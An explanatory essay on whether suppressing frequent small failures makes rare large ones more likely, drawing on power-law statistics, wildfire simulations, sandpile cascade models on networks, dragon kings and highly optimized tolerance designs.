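# Whether suppressing frequent small failures makes rare large failures more likely

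## What it means for small failures to affect large ones

A forest service that puts out every small fire it can reach may end up with more very large fires than if it had let some burn. Engineers have made similar claims about blackouts. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), for example, write in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* that some methods of suppressing small blackouts could, in the long run, raise the risk of large ones. Economists have made such claims about banking crises, and the same worry now applies to AI systems, whose developers remove common faults one after another by retraining, filters or new instructions.

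The claim that suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely is causal. It is easy to confuse with the simple arithmetic fact that once most small failures are gone, large ones make up a greater share of those that remain.

### Sizes, tails and power laws

Anyone who keeps records of failures can count how many fall in each size range, whether size means acres burned, customers without electricity or money lost. These counts form a distribution of failure sizes, and its tail contains the rare, very large failures. For many quantities the tail hardly matters. Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* compares human heights with the populations of American towns. The tallest adult on record was 4.8 times as tall as the shortest, while the largest city had at least 150,000 times as many people as the smallest town.

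City populations roughly follow a power law, a distribution in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. The formula is p(x) = Cx^(−α), where x is the size, C is a constant and α is the exponent. With α = 2.5, doubling the size divides the frequency by about 5.7, whether the size goes from 1 to 2 or from 1,000 to 2,000. Under a bell curve, frequency falls much faster, so events a thousand times the typical size practically never happen.

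Under a power law a few events can carry most of the total. For α above 2, Newman derives the fraction W of the total that belongs to the largest fraction P of events:

W = P^((α−2)/(α−1))

At α = 2.1, about the value Newman estimates for American fortunes, the top 20% hold about 86% of the total and the top 1% hold about 66%. At α = 3 the top 1% hold only 10%, so these shares depend heavily on α. The formula doesn't apply when α is 2 or below, because the distribution has no finite mean. The average of any record then depends heavily on its largest event, and the next event can change it greatly. Newman's estimates for the intensity of wars (1.80) and of solar flares (1.83) lie in that range. *Formalization of the generalized Pareto principle and structural typicality of the 20/80-rule* (2026) covers six data sets that plausibly follow a power law over their whole range, and all six are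 more lopsided than the 80/20 split. They range from one in which the top 15% hold 85% of the total to one in which the top 2.4% hold 97.6%.

Dobson and colleagues define the risk of a blackout as its probability multiplied by its cost. If probability falls with blackout size about as fast as cost rises, large blackouts carry as much risk as small ones, or more, even though they are rarer. If component failures were independent, probability would fall exponentially with size, and large blackouts would add almost nothing to the total risk.

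Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, found that few quantities obey a power law at all sizes. More often it holds only above some minimum, and they could rule it out for some of the quantities they tested. Newman thought the evidence for a power law in blackouts was too weak to include in his review, and suspected that forest fires follow one only up to a cutoff, beyond which larger fires become much rarer. The argument about suppression requires a tail heavy enough for the large failures to matter, but not an exact power law.

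### Share, average size, rate and total loss

Suppose a system has 1,000 failures a year, 10 of them large, and a new measure prevents 90% of the small ones but none of the large ones. That leaves 99 small failures and 10 large ones a year. The share of large failures (their fraction of all failures) rises from 1% to about 9%, while their rate (the number per year) stays at 10. An investigator who reads every failure report will now find a large failure in about one of every eleven reports instead of one in every hundred, and may well conclude, wrongly, that the system has become more dangerous.

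To calculate average size and total loss, suppose each small failure causes a loss of 1 and each large one a loss of 100. The table compares the case just described with three others, in which the large failures also change.

| Case | Small per year | Large per year | Share of large failures | Average cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the measure | 990 | 10 | 1% | 2.0 | 1,990 |
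| Large failures unaffected | 99 | 10 | 9% | 10.1 | 1,099 |
| Large failures rise by half | 99 | 15 | 13% | 14.0 | 1,599 |
| Half the large failures have the same causes as the small | 99 | 5.5 | 5% | 6.2 | 649 |
| All the large failures have the same causes as the small | 99 | 1 | 1% | 2.0 | 199 |

If large failures become half again as frequent, total cost still falls by a fifth. At these costs, large failures would have to nearly double in frequency before the measure did net harm. But if a large failure cost 1,000, one extra per year would cancel the whole saving. The more large failures cost relative to small ones, the more the measure's net effect depends on how often large failures occur.

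The average size is the least informative of these quantities. By Newman's formulas, the mean of a power law with α above 2 is (α−1)/(α−2) times the smallest size in the distribution. If every failure smaller than ten times that minimum is removed, the average size of the rest is therefore exactly ten times the original average, even though the large failures have not changed. At α = 2.5, this would remove 97% of the failures and 68% of the loss. At α = 2.1, it would remove 92% of the failures but only 21% of the loss.

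Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024), in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, found this selection in simulated wildfires. They ran the same ignitions, in the same weather and fuel, with and without firefighting. The simulated crews, like real ones, could put out mild fires far more easily than intense ones. Under the heaviest suppression, less land burned in total, but the proportion of each fire that burned at high severity was, on average, more than twice what it was with no suppression. The largest 1% of fires made up 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. Suppression raised the average severity by removing mild fires, not by making the simulated forest more flammable, because the model did not let fuel build up from one fire to the next. Kreider and colleagues call this the suppression bias and distinguish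 it from the suppression paradox, in which fuel that does not burn today feeds a worse fire later. In the simulation, the "more severe" of their title describes the average fire.

Suppressing small failures does not necessarily increase the share of total damage caused by large ones. In the Mediterranean landscapes simulated in *How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes*, strong active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%. It also lowered large fires' share of the burned area from a starting level of 82–85%.

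### How the rate could really rise

Suppressing small failures can raise the rate of large ones only if it changes something in the system itself. Researchers have described several ways this could happen.

Small failures sometimes reduce the buildup that drives large ones, such as brush in a forest or debt in an economy. Without small failures, the buildup continues until something triggers a large one. The theory of self-organized criticality (SOC) starts from this idea. It holds that slow buildup and sudden release drive some systems to a state in which failures of every size occur.

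When a system has had few recent failures, people are also tempted to run it closer to the point at which it fails, which reduces its margin. Dobson and colleagues describe a grid where demand grows by about 2% a year while engineers strengthen the lines involved in recent blackouts. With fewer blackouts, engineers make fewer upgrades, and growing demand reduces the margin.

Protection may move from rare hazards to common ones if both draw on the same budget of money or attention. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT), the theory that systems optimised against expected disturbances become fragile to unexpected ones, is a mathematical version of this idea. Protection may also lead people to put more at risk. They build houses behind a levee because it has kept the river out, and a flood that tops it then destroys far more than it would have before the houses were built.

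Lastly, suppressing small failures can make large ones more likely by depriving people of practice and warning. *Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) describes a shunting yard near Oslo that had run for nearly forty years without a serious accident. The rules required a parking brake on any train that stood for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard knew the rule or had ever followed it. In March 2010, an operator released the track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled out of control down to the harbour.

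Newman notes that many different mechanisms produce power laws, so a power law in the failure records is not evidence for any particular route. Dobson and colleagues attribute the power law in the North American blackout records to something like SOC, but they also cite a HOT-based fit to the same data. Weron and Simonsen (2005), in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, doubted the SOC explanation after analysing 19 years of blackouts.

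### The opposite hypothesis: shared causes

Small and large failures may instead have the same causes, in which case removing those causes prevents both. H. W. Heinrich, who had worked mostly in insurance, proposed this for factory accidents in 1931, and safety specialists call it the common cause hypothesis. Suppose a worker habitually steps over a moving belt. Usually nothing happens, but occasionally the worker gets a bruise, and very rarely the worker loses a leg. The act is the same each time and the outcome depends on luck, so a guard rail that makes crossings rarer also makes both kinds of injury rarer.

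On this view, a small failure does little harm and provides information about a large one that has not happened yet. Much of modern safety practice depends on this view being right. Wright (2002), in *The analysis of UK railway accidents and incidents*, notes that organisations justify near-miss reporting, and the hours their staff spend on it, by the hope of preventing major accidents. Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020), in *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, give a looser version for complicated organisations, in which similar networks of influencing factors may contribute to near misses and to accidents.

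The hypothesis is plausible about what starts a failure but much less so about what makes it severe. Wright argues that both its supporters and its critics have confused severity, frequency and causation. The 1980 edition of Heinrich's own book, which lists two co-authors, rejects the hypothesis on nearly the same grounds. A steady ratio of minor to major accidents is not good evidence for it, because two sets of accidents with separate causes can also keep a steady ratio for years. Evidence about causes is better, and Wright's comparison of 240 railway incidents gave the hypothesis qualified support.

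In a cascade, a failure spreads as each failed part overloads or triggers others. A large blackout, for example, can begin when a power line touches an overgrown tree. If the utility trims the tree, it prevents a blackout that would probably have been small but might have been large. If it leaves the tree alone and gets better at containing trouble while only a few lines are overloaded, it mostly stops cascades that would have stayed small anyway. Both policies reduce the number of small blackouts, but only trimming can be expected to reduce large ones in proportion. Whether suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely in a given system therefore depends partly on how people suppress the small ones.

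The two hypotheses can also both be true. A measure can remove shared causes immediately and let stored load build up over the following decades. The net effect on the rate of large failures is what matters, and it cannot be inferred from the share of failures that are large. In the table, that share rises fivefold in the case where the number of large failures falls by almost half.

### What evidence could separate them

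A useful test starts with the absolute rate of large failures, such as the number per year, per train-kilometre or per million uses, with the threshold for "large" fixed in advance. Counts of small failures are a poor substitute because they depend on whether people report them. Reported incidents on Norway's main railway lines rose from 2,722 in 2002 to 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll thought the rise could reflect more hazards, more alert staff or better reporting, but could not firmly establish which.

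The rate of large failures also has to be compared with a baseline, since droughts, traffic and demand change for reasons unrelated to suppression. The ideal baseline is a similar system where nobody suppressed the small failures, but such systems are scarce. Kreider and colleagues used simulation because firefighting is so widespread that virtually no landscape is free of it. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under its assumptions, but not how much of the real rate the mechanism explains.

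Detecting a change in the rate of large failures can also take decades. Norwegian railways had two major accidents in the fifty years to 2011, one in 1975 that killed 27 people and one in 2000 that killed 19. At that rate, a given decade has about a 67% chance of containing none. If the danger doubled, the chance would still be 45%, so a decade without a major accident is weak evidence about the level of danger. Even with ten large failures a year, as in the example, a real rise to twelve would need about 22 years of records on each side of the change to stand out by two standard deviations, and that assumes the failures are independent of one another.

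Slow adaptation also delays any increase in large failures. In Dobson and colleagues' grid model, small outages became less frequent when operators got better at resolving small overloads, but large outages increased only after demand and upgrades had settled into a new balance. Anyone who evaluated the change before then would have judged it a success.

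## Sandpile models of networks: avoiding small cascades enlarges the largest

In 1987, the physicists Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld published a simplified model of a sandpile in which small failures relieve the buildup behind large ones. It became the standard example of self-organized criticality (SOC). The grains can represent any load that one part of a system passes to its neighbours when it fails, such as current on a power line or losses at a bank. The model represents real sand rather badly because it deals only in whole grains, while the slope of a real pile varies continuously, as the textbook *Complex and Adaptive Dynamical Systems* (2008) points out.

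### Grains, capacity and toppling

The model runs on any network of nodes joined by links. Each node can hold one grain fewer than it has neighbours, so a node with three neighbours has a capacity of two. At each step, one grain falls on a random node. If that node is already full, it topples and sends one grain to each neighbour. Any neighbour that was full then topples too, and the cascade continues until no node is over capacity, after which the next grain falls. The size of a cascade is the number of topplings, and a grain that topples nothing counts as a cascade of size zero.

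Sand must also be able to leave the network, or the network would fill up. In the original model, grains fell off the edge of a square grid. A network has no such boundary, so modellers let each moving grain disappear with a small probability ε. Because only moving grains can disappear, load leaves the system only through cascades, and most of the results below depend on that rule.

In a network that starts empty, cascades die out at once, almost no sand disappears, and the load rises grain by grain. As more nodes fill up, each toppling is more likely to set off others, so cascades get longer and remove more sand. If the load rises too far, a very large cascade brings it back down. Mikaberidze, Plaud and D'Souza (2023), in *Dragon kings in self-organized criticality systems*, describe this as a balance between driving (the incoming sand) and dissipation (the outgoing sand). The balance usually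 lies close to the critical point, where each failure causes on average one more. The load gets there without being tuned, which is why physicists call the criticality self-organized.

In simulations, a node with k neighbours is about equally likely to hold any number of grains from 0 to k − 1, according to Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*. A grain that reaches the node therefore topples it with probability 1/k, and a toppled node sends out k grains, so one moving grain leads on average to k × 1/k = 1 further moving grain, whatever k is. On most networks the cascade sizes then follow a power law with an exponent of 3/2, which is below 2, the range in which the largest events dominate any record.

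Losses pull the system slightly below the critical point. If a moving grain disappears with probability f, each toppling causes 1 − f others on average, as Fiagbe, de Kemmeter and Carletti (2026) calculate in *Sandpile Models on complex networks*. Cascade sizes then follow the power law only up to a cutoff, but this cutoff is very large when f is small, so the system still produces cascades of widely different sizes.

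These calculations assume that the branches of a cascade are independent, an assumption that fails when a node's neighbours are also neighbours of one another. In simulations by Fiagbe and colleagues, more clustering of this kind made large cascades more likely than the calculations predict.

### Sand in must equal sand out

Noël, Brummitt and D'Souza (2013), in *Controlling Self-Organizing Dynamics on Networks Using Models that Self-Organize*, asked what happens when someone tries to prevent cascades in such a system. They used a random network in which every node has three neighbours. Their controller can only influence where each new grain lands, and cannot strengthen nodes, change links or remove sand. With probability μ the grain lands on a full node and starts a cascade, and otherwise it lands on a node with room. A low μ corresponds to avoiding fires or blackouts whenever possible,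 and a high μ to starting small ones on purpose. If nobody intervenes, μ is the fraction of nodes that are full.

The main result follows from counting grains. Each toppling sends out three grains, and each of them disappears with probability ε, so a cascade of s topplings removes 3εs grains on average. One grain enters at every step. Once the load has stopped drifting up or down, one grain must also leave per step on average, so

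3ε × (mean cascade size) = 1

This mean includes the cascades of size zero. If only a fraction μ of grains start a cascade, the cascades that do occur must have a mean size M of

M = 1/(3εμ)

With ε = 0.05, M is about 133 topplings at μ = 0.05 and 6.7 at μ = 0.99. The controller can choose between many small cascades and a few large ones, but the total number of topplings stays the same.

The mean size also shows how close the system is to the critical point. Let b be the number of further topplings that each toppling causes. The first node in a cascade has three neighbours that might topple. Every later node has two, because the third has just toppled and passed it the grain. The first node therefore causes 1.5b topplings and every later one causes b, which adds up to M = (1 + b/2)/(1 − b), or

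b = (M − 1)/(M + ½)

This gives b = 0.79 at μ = 0.99 and b = 0.99 at μ = 0.05, just below the critical value of 1. When new grains keep landing on nodes with room, the network fills up, so a cascade that starts reaches more full nodes. About 52% of a full node's neighbours are also full at μ = 0.05, compared with 42% at μ = 0.99 and 53% at the critical point.

A larger mean among the cascades that remain could still be the selection effect from the previous section, so we need the absolute rate of large cascades to tell whether they become more likely. The table uses the same branching approximation at ε = 0.05 and counts each toppled node once.

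| μ | Cascades per 10,000 grains | Mean size | Further topplings per toppling | Cascades of 100 or more | Cascades of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 9,900 | 6.7 | 0.79 | 3 | practically none |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | 13 | 0.89 | 78 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 500 | 133 | 0.99 | 71 | 14 |

Lowering μ from 0.5 to 0.05 prevents nine in ten cascades and slightly reduces the number that reach 100 topplings. But cascades of 1,000 or more topplings increase from about one per 100 million grains to one per 730. An investigator who defined "large" as 100 or more topplings would have missed this increase.

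Noël and colleagues' predictions agreed well with their simulations of a network of a million nodes. Triggering a cascade 99% of the time cut off the tail of the cascade-size distribution early, while triggering one only 5% of the time made the tail much heavier. Turalska and Swami (2020), in *Greedy control of cascading failures in interdependent networks*, applied the same control to a network of 5,000 nodes with four neighbours each. Without control, that network had a μ of about 0.37. Below this value, cascades that covered nearly the whole network became more likely, and above it small cascades dominated.

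### When fewer, larger cascades are worse

The total number of topplings is fixed, so suppression does no harm if damage is proportional to cascade size. At ε = 0.05, there are 6.7 topplings per grain whether they occur in small cascades or large ones. If days without cascades also have value, the best policy under proportional damage is to suppress as many cascades as possible. Suppression becomes a mistake only when one cascade of 1,000 topplings does sufficiently more damage than ten cascades of 100.

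Noël and colleagues tried two cost functions with that property. In one, each toppling beyond the first 10,000 costs about seven times as much as each earlier one. In the other, cost grows as cascade size to the power 1.5. Every step without a cascade earns a benefit of 1. With both functions, the expected cost was lowest at an intermediate μ. In their supplement, they repeat the analysis with an idealised distribution of cascade sizes and somewhat different costs, and the best values of μ are 0.375 and 0.241. The controller should start small cascades more often when the cost of large ones rises more steeply.

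All of these cost functions are invented, so they show that a best level of suppression can exist, but not where it lies for a real grid or forest. There is also no general reason to expect the uncontrolled level to be the best. Turalska and Swami find the optimum near the uncontrolled μ of 0.37 because they chose their cost function to put it there.

Starting cascades on purpose also has a limit, because μ cannot exceed 1. If ε is only 0.001, cascades average 333 topplings even when every grain starts one, and each toppling causes 0.996 others on average. In a system that loses load this slowly, the controller can do little about large cascades by choosing where grains land.

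### Small avalanches on purpose

Ski resorts have long set off small avalanches to keep snow from building up into a large one. Cajueiro and Andrade (2013), in *Controlling self-organized criticality in sandpile models*, tried this on a grid where sand slides in one direction only. For each full site in one region, their controller simulates what would happen if a grain landed there. If the resulting avalanche would reach a chosen size, the controller empties the site in advance by pushing its grain to a neighbour.

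This made large avalanches in the region much rarer but small ones more common. A chosen size of 4 required about one intervention every three steps, and a size of 8 required about one every eight. Emptying random full sites, with equally frequent checks, helped far less.

Simulating every possible avalanche takes a lot of computation. *Controlling self-organized criticality in complex networks* (Cajueiro and Andrade, 2013) describes a rule for networks that needs less, in which the controller checks only the best-connected 5% or 10% of nodes and topples any that are full. These hubs hold the most sand and scatter it most widely when they topple. The biggest avalanches disappeared in networks with a few very large hubs. They became rarer but still occurred in networks with more even connections, where the controller also had to step in more often. The rule also worked on a map of the western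 United States power grid with 4,941 nodes.

These results agree with the sand balance, since more frequent cascades can each be smaller and together still remove all the sand that arrives. The balance cannot show how much the choice of small failures matters. In these results, a controller who lets random small failures happen gets much less protection than one who picks the places where load has piled up.

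### Suppression that removes the load

The trade-off between small and large cascades assumes that the inflow of one grain per step and the loss probability ε are fixed. Operators who can change either one can avoid the trade-off. If they remove a fraction d of the incoming sand by some route other than cascades, the balance becomes 3εμM = 1 − d, and both the number of cascades and their average size can be low. For example, removing 90% of the sand at μ = 0.05 reduces the mean cascade from 133 topplings to 13, the same as at μ = 0.5 with no removal.

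Cajueiro and Andrade mention grain removal as the easier strategy in practice, but set it aside because it changes the dynamics so much. de Jongh, Járai and colleagues (2026) study this strategy in *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* and prove exact results. Their controller may remove one grain from any node before each new grain is added. They look for the policy that minimises the combined long-run penalty for topplings and removals.

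The simplest case is a row of L nodes with sand falling off both ends. Without any removal, each new grain causes (L + 1)(L + 2)/12 topplings on average, or about 859 for a row of 100. A controller who always removes the leftmost grain eventually has a pile that never topples. A controller who does much less, watching only the two middle nodes and removing a grain whenever either holds any, still lowers the average to 208, with removals on 51% of steps. Leaving the pile alone is the best policy only if removing a grain is at least as bad as 1,275 topplings, because a grain taken from the middle prevents that many in the long run.

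These theorems concern the average avalanche, not the probability of very large ones. *Optimal local interventions in the two-dimensional Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Boucherie and van Lieshout, 2026) analyses how removing sand from a square block of full nodes on a square grid affects the next avalanche there. The best places to remove sand balance shrinking the largest avalanches with shrinking as many avalanches as possible.

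*Robustness and Assortativity for Diffusion-like Processes in Scale-free Networks* (2011) provides more direct evidence about the tail, using a simple model of spreading financial distress. Making the largest hubs immune lowered the probability of the biggest avalanches, and it always worked better than making the same number of random nodes immune. The exponent of the power law stayed at 3/2, so very large failures can become rarer without the exponent changing.

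The sandpile model implies that suppressing small failures makes large ones more likely if the suppression leaves the load in place and small failures were the main way for load to leave. It does not imply this for all suppression. Whether the result applies to a real system depends on where the load goes when a small failure does not happen.

### Linking two networks

A network can also shed load by passing it to another network. Brummitt and colleagues simulated two networks of 2,000 nodes each and linked a fraction p of each network's nodes to the other network. Raising p from 0.0005 to 0.075 made cascades that toppled more than half of one network 70% less likely, because the second network absorbed load that would have kept the cascade going. But small cascades of up to about 50 topplings became more common. An owner who wanted to minimize small cascades would therefore cut all the links,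 which would make large cascades more common.

When p rose above about 0.075, large cascades became more frequent again. Cascades from the other network could then cross over easily, and each link also raised the capacity of the two nodes it joined. Nodes with higher capacity can store more sand, which later feeds a cascade.

Each added link made the largest cascades across the two networks combined somewhat larger. To test whether the extra capacity was responsible, Brummitt and colleagues turned existing internal links into links between the networks, which left every node's capacity the same. The largest cascades then hardly grew, so the earlier increase came mainly from the additional stored load rather than from the connections themselves.

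They also ran the model on maps of two linked power grids in the southeastern United States and got similar results. But the sandpile ignores the laws that govern electric current, so these runs mainly test the effect of a realistic layout. Models of actual blackouts must include demand, upgrades and power flow.

The problem is harder when linked networks have separate controllers. Turalska and Swami gave each of two linked networks its own μ and found that a controller who suppressed cascades did best if the neighbouring network kept triggering small ones. The first network then had few cascades of its own, and the neighbour's frequent small ones rarely spread far enough to harm it. Turalska and Swami call this arrangement parasitic because only one network benefits. A policy that looks successful in one network's records may therefore work only because the neighbouring network tolerates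 small failures.

### Dragon kings

In some systems the largest failures are more common than a power law predicts. Didier Sornette, who studies financial crashes and other extreme events, named them dragon kings. They form a separate bump at the far end of the distribution, and they usually come from a self-reinforcing process that plays no part in smaller failures.

Mikaberidze and colleagues show that an ordinary SOC system can produce dragon kings. The load can pass the critical point and keep rising without immediately causing a large cascade, because the next few grains may land where they do little. When a large cascade finally starts, it continues until it has removed the whole surplus, so its size is roughly the surplus divided by ε. This happens when load arrives in steps that are large compared with the rate of loss. For the random networks they studied, dragon kings appear when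 the step is much larger than a constant times ε^(2/3), and simulations with 5,000 nodes fitted that boundary. Smaller steps and faster dissipation reduce the danger. With enough dissipation, small cascades remove the surplus before it builds up.

Repair rules can have the same result in models that aren't sandpiles. In the model from *Self-Organization of Dragon Kings* (Lin, Burghardt and colleagues, 2017), every node is either weak or strong. Each step picks a random node, which becomes weak if it is strong and fails if it is weak. A weak node also fails as soon as one of its neighbours does. After the cascade, all the failed nodes return to service, and each has a small chance of becoming strong. Maintenance thus goes where failures have just occurred, as is common practice for power grids.

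If strong nodes never fail, cascades stay within clusters of weak nodes, and their sizes follow a power law with a cutoff. If strong nodes fail once two of their neighbours have failed, the model produces dragon kings in which more than 99.9% of all nodes fail. Such a strong node stops any cascade that reaches only one of its neighbours, as most small cascades do. A large cluster of failing weak nodes is likely to include two neighbours of some strong node, which then fails and spreads the cascade to the next cluster. The larger the cascade grows, the more strong nodes it can bring down. The size of the first cluster to fail predicted with high accuracy whether a dragon king would follow, while the fraction of weak nodes in the whole network was usually a poor predictor.

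This model shows how protection can work against small failures and still fail in large ones, but it doesn't test the sand-balance argument, because nobody in it sets out to suppress small failures. More repair helped in every case, and a slightly higher chance of strengthening failed nodes made dragon kings much rarer. When Lin and colleagues kept the overall rate of upgrades the same but upgraded randomly chosen weak nodes instead of nodes that had just failed, dragon kings became more frequent. When they instead sampled several weak nodes and strengthened one in the largest cluster they found, dragon kings became rarer by orders of magnitude.

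## Designs optimised against expected hazards

Unlike the sandpile, many real systems are designed with particular hazards in mind, as when an engineer chooses where to put fuses or a forester chooses where to cut firebreaks. Carlson and Doyle argue in *Highly Optimized Tolerance* that such choices can themselves produce a power law of failure sizes. Their theory, highly optimized tolerance (HOT), also covers living things, with natural selection in place of the designer.

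Unlike the sandpile, the HOT models contain no stored load, so preventing a small failure doesn't in itself make a large one more likely. It can do so indirectly if people prevent the small failure by moving protection away from somewhere else.

### A forest with planned firebreaks

Carlson and Doyle used a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which is either empty or holds a tree. A single spark lands on the grid, and if it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until empty cells stop it. The yield is the average fraction of the grid that still holds trees afterwards. An empty grid has a yield of zero, and so does a full one, because any spark burns all of it.

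Suppose first that the trees stand at random. While they are sparse, fires stay small and the yield rises with the density of trees. At a density of about 59%, on a large grid, the trees start to form one connected cluster that reaches from side to side. This density is the grid's critical point, and the yield of a random forest peaks there. Above it, the yield of a very large grid is

Y = ρ − P²

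where ρ is the density and P is the chance that a given cell belongs to the giant cluster. The spark hits the cluster with probability P and then burns a fraction P of the grid. At a density of 90%, nearly every tree belongs to the cluster, so the yield is about 0.9 − 0.81, or 0.09.

A forester who knows where sparks usually land can do far better. In Carlson and Doyle's example, sparks concentrate in the upper left corner and are more than 10^20 times less likely in the lower right. They first designed a forest using only straight firebreaks across the whole grid, searching for the best number and positions. They also tried starting with an empty grid and planting one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. The second method passed the critical density without any visible change and reached yields above 0.9. Since the yield can't exceed the density, fewer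 than a tenth of the cells then served as firebreaks.

Step-by-step improvement of this kind doesn't always find the best design. *Optimal Network Design under Node Failures* (2026) reports that adding links one at a time found the optimum only when that meant linking every node to every other. The approach seems to work well for the forest. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion* (2002), Newman, Girvan and Farmer planted trees the same way and got results close to the global optimum.

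Both kinds of design put many firebreaks where sparks are common and few where they are rare, so a spark burns a small patch in the upper left corner and a large one in the lower right. Newman and colleagues solved a continuous version of the model and found that, on a flat surface, the best patch area is proportional to the density of sparks raised to the power −2/3. Where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, patches should be 100 times larger. Sparks land in such a patch a tenth as often as in a small one, but each fire burns 100 times as much.

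This is how sparks that follow a bell curve can produce a power law of fire sizes, but not every pattern of sparks does so. Marković and Gros (2013), in *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature*, point out that sparks spread evenly over the grid, or confined to one small region, produce no heavy tail. With evenly spread sparks, the best patches are all the same size.

Optimisation does not make large fires more common than they would be without any design. At the same density, fires are much smaller in the designed forests than in a random one. Of the four forests Carlson and Doyle compared, the random one near the critical point had the fewest trees but the largest fires on average. A HOT forest does worse on large fires only when compared with a forest whose firebreaks are spread more evenly.

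### Four marks of a HOT system

Carlson and Doyle list four marks of a HOT system:

- high yield, and robustness to designed-for disturbances, which are the ones that the designers expected and protected against
- extreme sensitivity to design flaws and unexpected disturbances
- a specialised, highly structured layout
- a power law of failure sizes

They consider the power law the least important of these, because systems at a critical point have one too.

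An optimised forest is sensitive to changes in where sparks land. If it was optimised for a bell curve of sparks but receives them evenly across the grid, the frequency of fires rises in proportion to their size, so fires of 100 trees become ten times as common as fires of 10. The large patches were safe only because sparks seldom landed there. In a random forest, it doesn't matter where sparks land, because every place is the same on average.

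A single missing barrier cell can also do harm. Suppose a firebreak separates a patch of 10 trees in the spark-prone corner from a patch of 40. If a tree grows in the firebreak, the frequent fires of 10 trees become frequent fires of 51. In a random forest, one extra tree barely changes the distribution of fire sizes. Carlson and Doyle's word for this weakness in designed forests, "hypersensitivity", is a little strong for a single gap, which usually joins only two patches. The damage depends on the size of the neighbouring patch and how often sparks land near the gap.

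A straight, smooth water pipe is a physical example of an optimised design. Water can flow through it without turbulence up to a Reynolds number (a measure that rises with flow speed) of about 100,000, whereas in rough, twisting pipes it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries much more water at the same pressure, but slight vibration or roughness of its wall can remove this advantage.

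The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket is a more costly example. Alderson and Doyle (2010) recount in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* how a software fault crashed the main flight computer shortly after launch. The rocket switched to its backup, which had crashed moments earlier for the same reason. The faulty code was left over from Ariane 4, and Ariane 5 didn't need it in that phase of the flight. A backup computer protects against broken hardware, but not against a bug that both computers share.

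Alderson and Doyle call a property of a system robust if it stays the same under a stated set of disturbances. The same property may be fragile under others, so calling a whole system "robust" without naming the property and the disturbances tells us very little. They also describe a spiral in which engineers add complexity to fix one fragility, the complexity creates new fragilities, and engineers add more complexity to fix those. Software is their clearest example, because near-perfect digital hardware has moved much of the risk into the programs. But they support the spiral with examples rather than counts of failures, so it remains unclear how often a fix creates more risk than it removes.

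### A budget for three hazards

The forest model combines the layout of the barriers with the choice of which hazards to protect against. Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse a simpler model that covers only the second, in *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*. In this probability-loss-resource model, each class of hazard has a fixed probability p, the planner gives it an amount of resource r, and the loss from a hazard of that class falls as r grows. The classes interact only through the total budget. The model generalises Claude Shannon's theory of data compression, in which more common symbols get shorter codes.

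In the simplest case, loss = 1/resource. Firebreaks along a narrow strip of forest work like this, since twice as many breaks make each patch half as long. (The full model also subtracts a constant from the loss, which has no effect on the best allocation.) With a budget of 1 and three classes, the planner minimises

average loss = p₁/r₁ + p₂/r₂ + p₃/r₃, where r₁ + r₂ + r₃ = 1

Adding resource to class i lowers the average loss at a rate of pᵢ/rᵢ². If this rate were higher for one class than for another, the planner could lower the loss further by moving resource from the second class to the first. The rates are therefore equal at the optimum, so each rᵢ is proportional to the square root of pᵢ.

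Let the probabilities be 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are about 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, so the classes receive about 70%, 22% and 7% of the budget. The table compares this allocation with several others. Its last column gives the average loss if the probabilities later become 0.60, 0.10 and 0.30 while the allocation stays the same.

| Allocation | Loss, common class | Loss, middle class | Loss, rarest class | Average loss | Average after the change |
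|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| In proportion to probability | 1.11 | 11.1 | 100 | 3 | 31.8 |
| Lowest average loss | 1.42 | 4.50 | 13.5 | 1.82 | 5.35 |
| The same, with 0.03 moved from the rarest class to the common one | 1.36 | 4.50 | 22.7 | 1.86 | 8.06 |
| The same, with 0.3 of new resource for the common class | 1.00 | 4.50 | 13.5 | 1.44 | 5.09 |

Compared with equal shares, the optimised design cuts the average loss by 39% but makes the loss from the rarest class 4.5 times as large. If "large" means a loss above 10, the optimisation raises the rate of large losses from zero to one per 100 hazards. Spending in strict proportion to probability leaves too little for rare hazards. The average loss is no lower than with equal shares, and the loss from the rarest class is 100.

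The optimised design is also more vulnerable to a change in the hazards. Equal shares lose 3 whatever the probabilities. The optimised design loses 5.35 on average after the change, because nearly a third of the hazards now fall in the class with the least protection. A planner who knew the new probabilities could reduce the average loss to 2.68. Marković and Gros note that a system can stay close to its optimum if it keeps adapting and the hazards change slowly enough. A sudden change gives it no time to adapt.

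### Where the protection comes from

Now suppose the planner adds 0.3 of new resource to reduce losses from common hazards. The loss from a common hazard falls from 1.42 to 1.00, and the average loss falls from 1.82 to 1.44. The rarest class still has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 13.5. Its share of the total loss rises from 7.4% to 9.4%, but only because the other losses have shrunk.

The result is different if the planner has to stay within the old budget. Moving 0.03 from the rarest class to the common one lowers the common loss by only 4% but raises the rarest loss from 13.5 to 22.7. The average loss hardly changes. Since 90 in every 100 hazards belong to the common class, the planner would usually see a slight improvement, and might wait a long time to see the larger loss from the rarest class.

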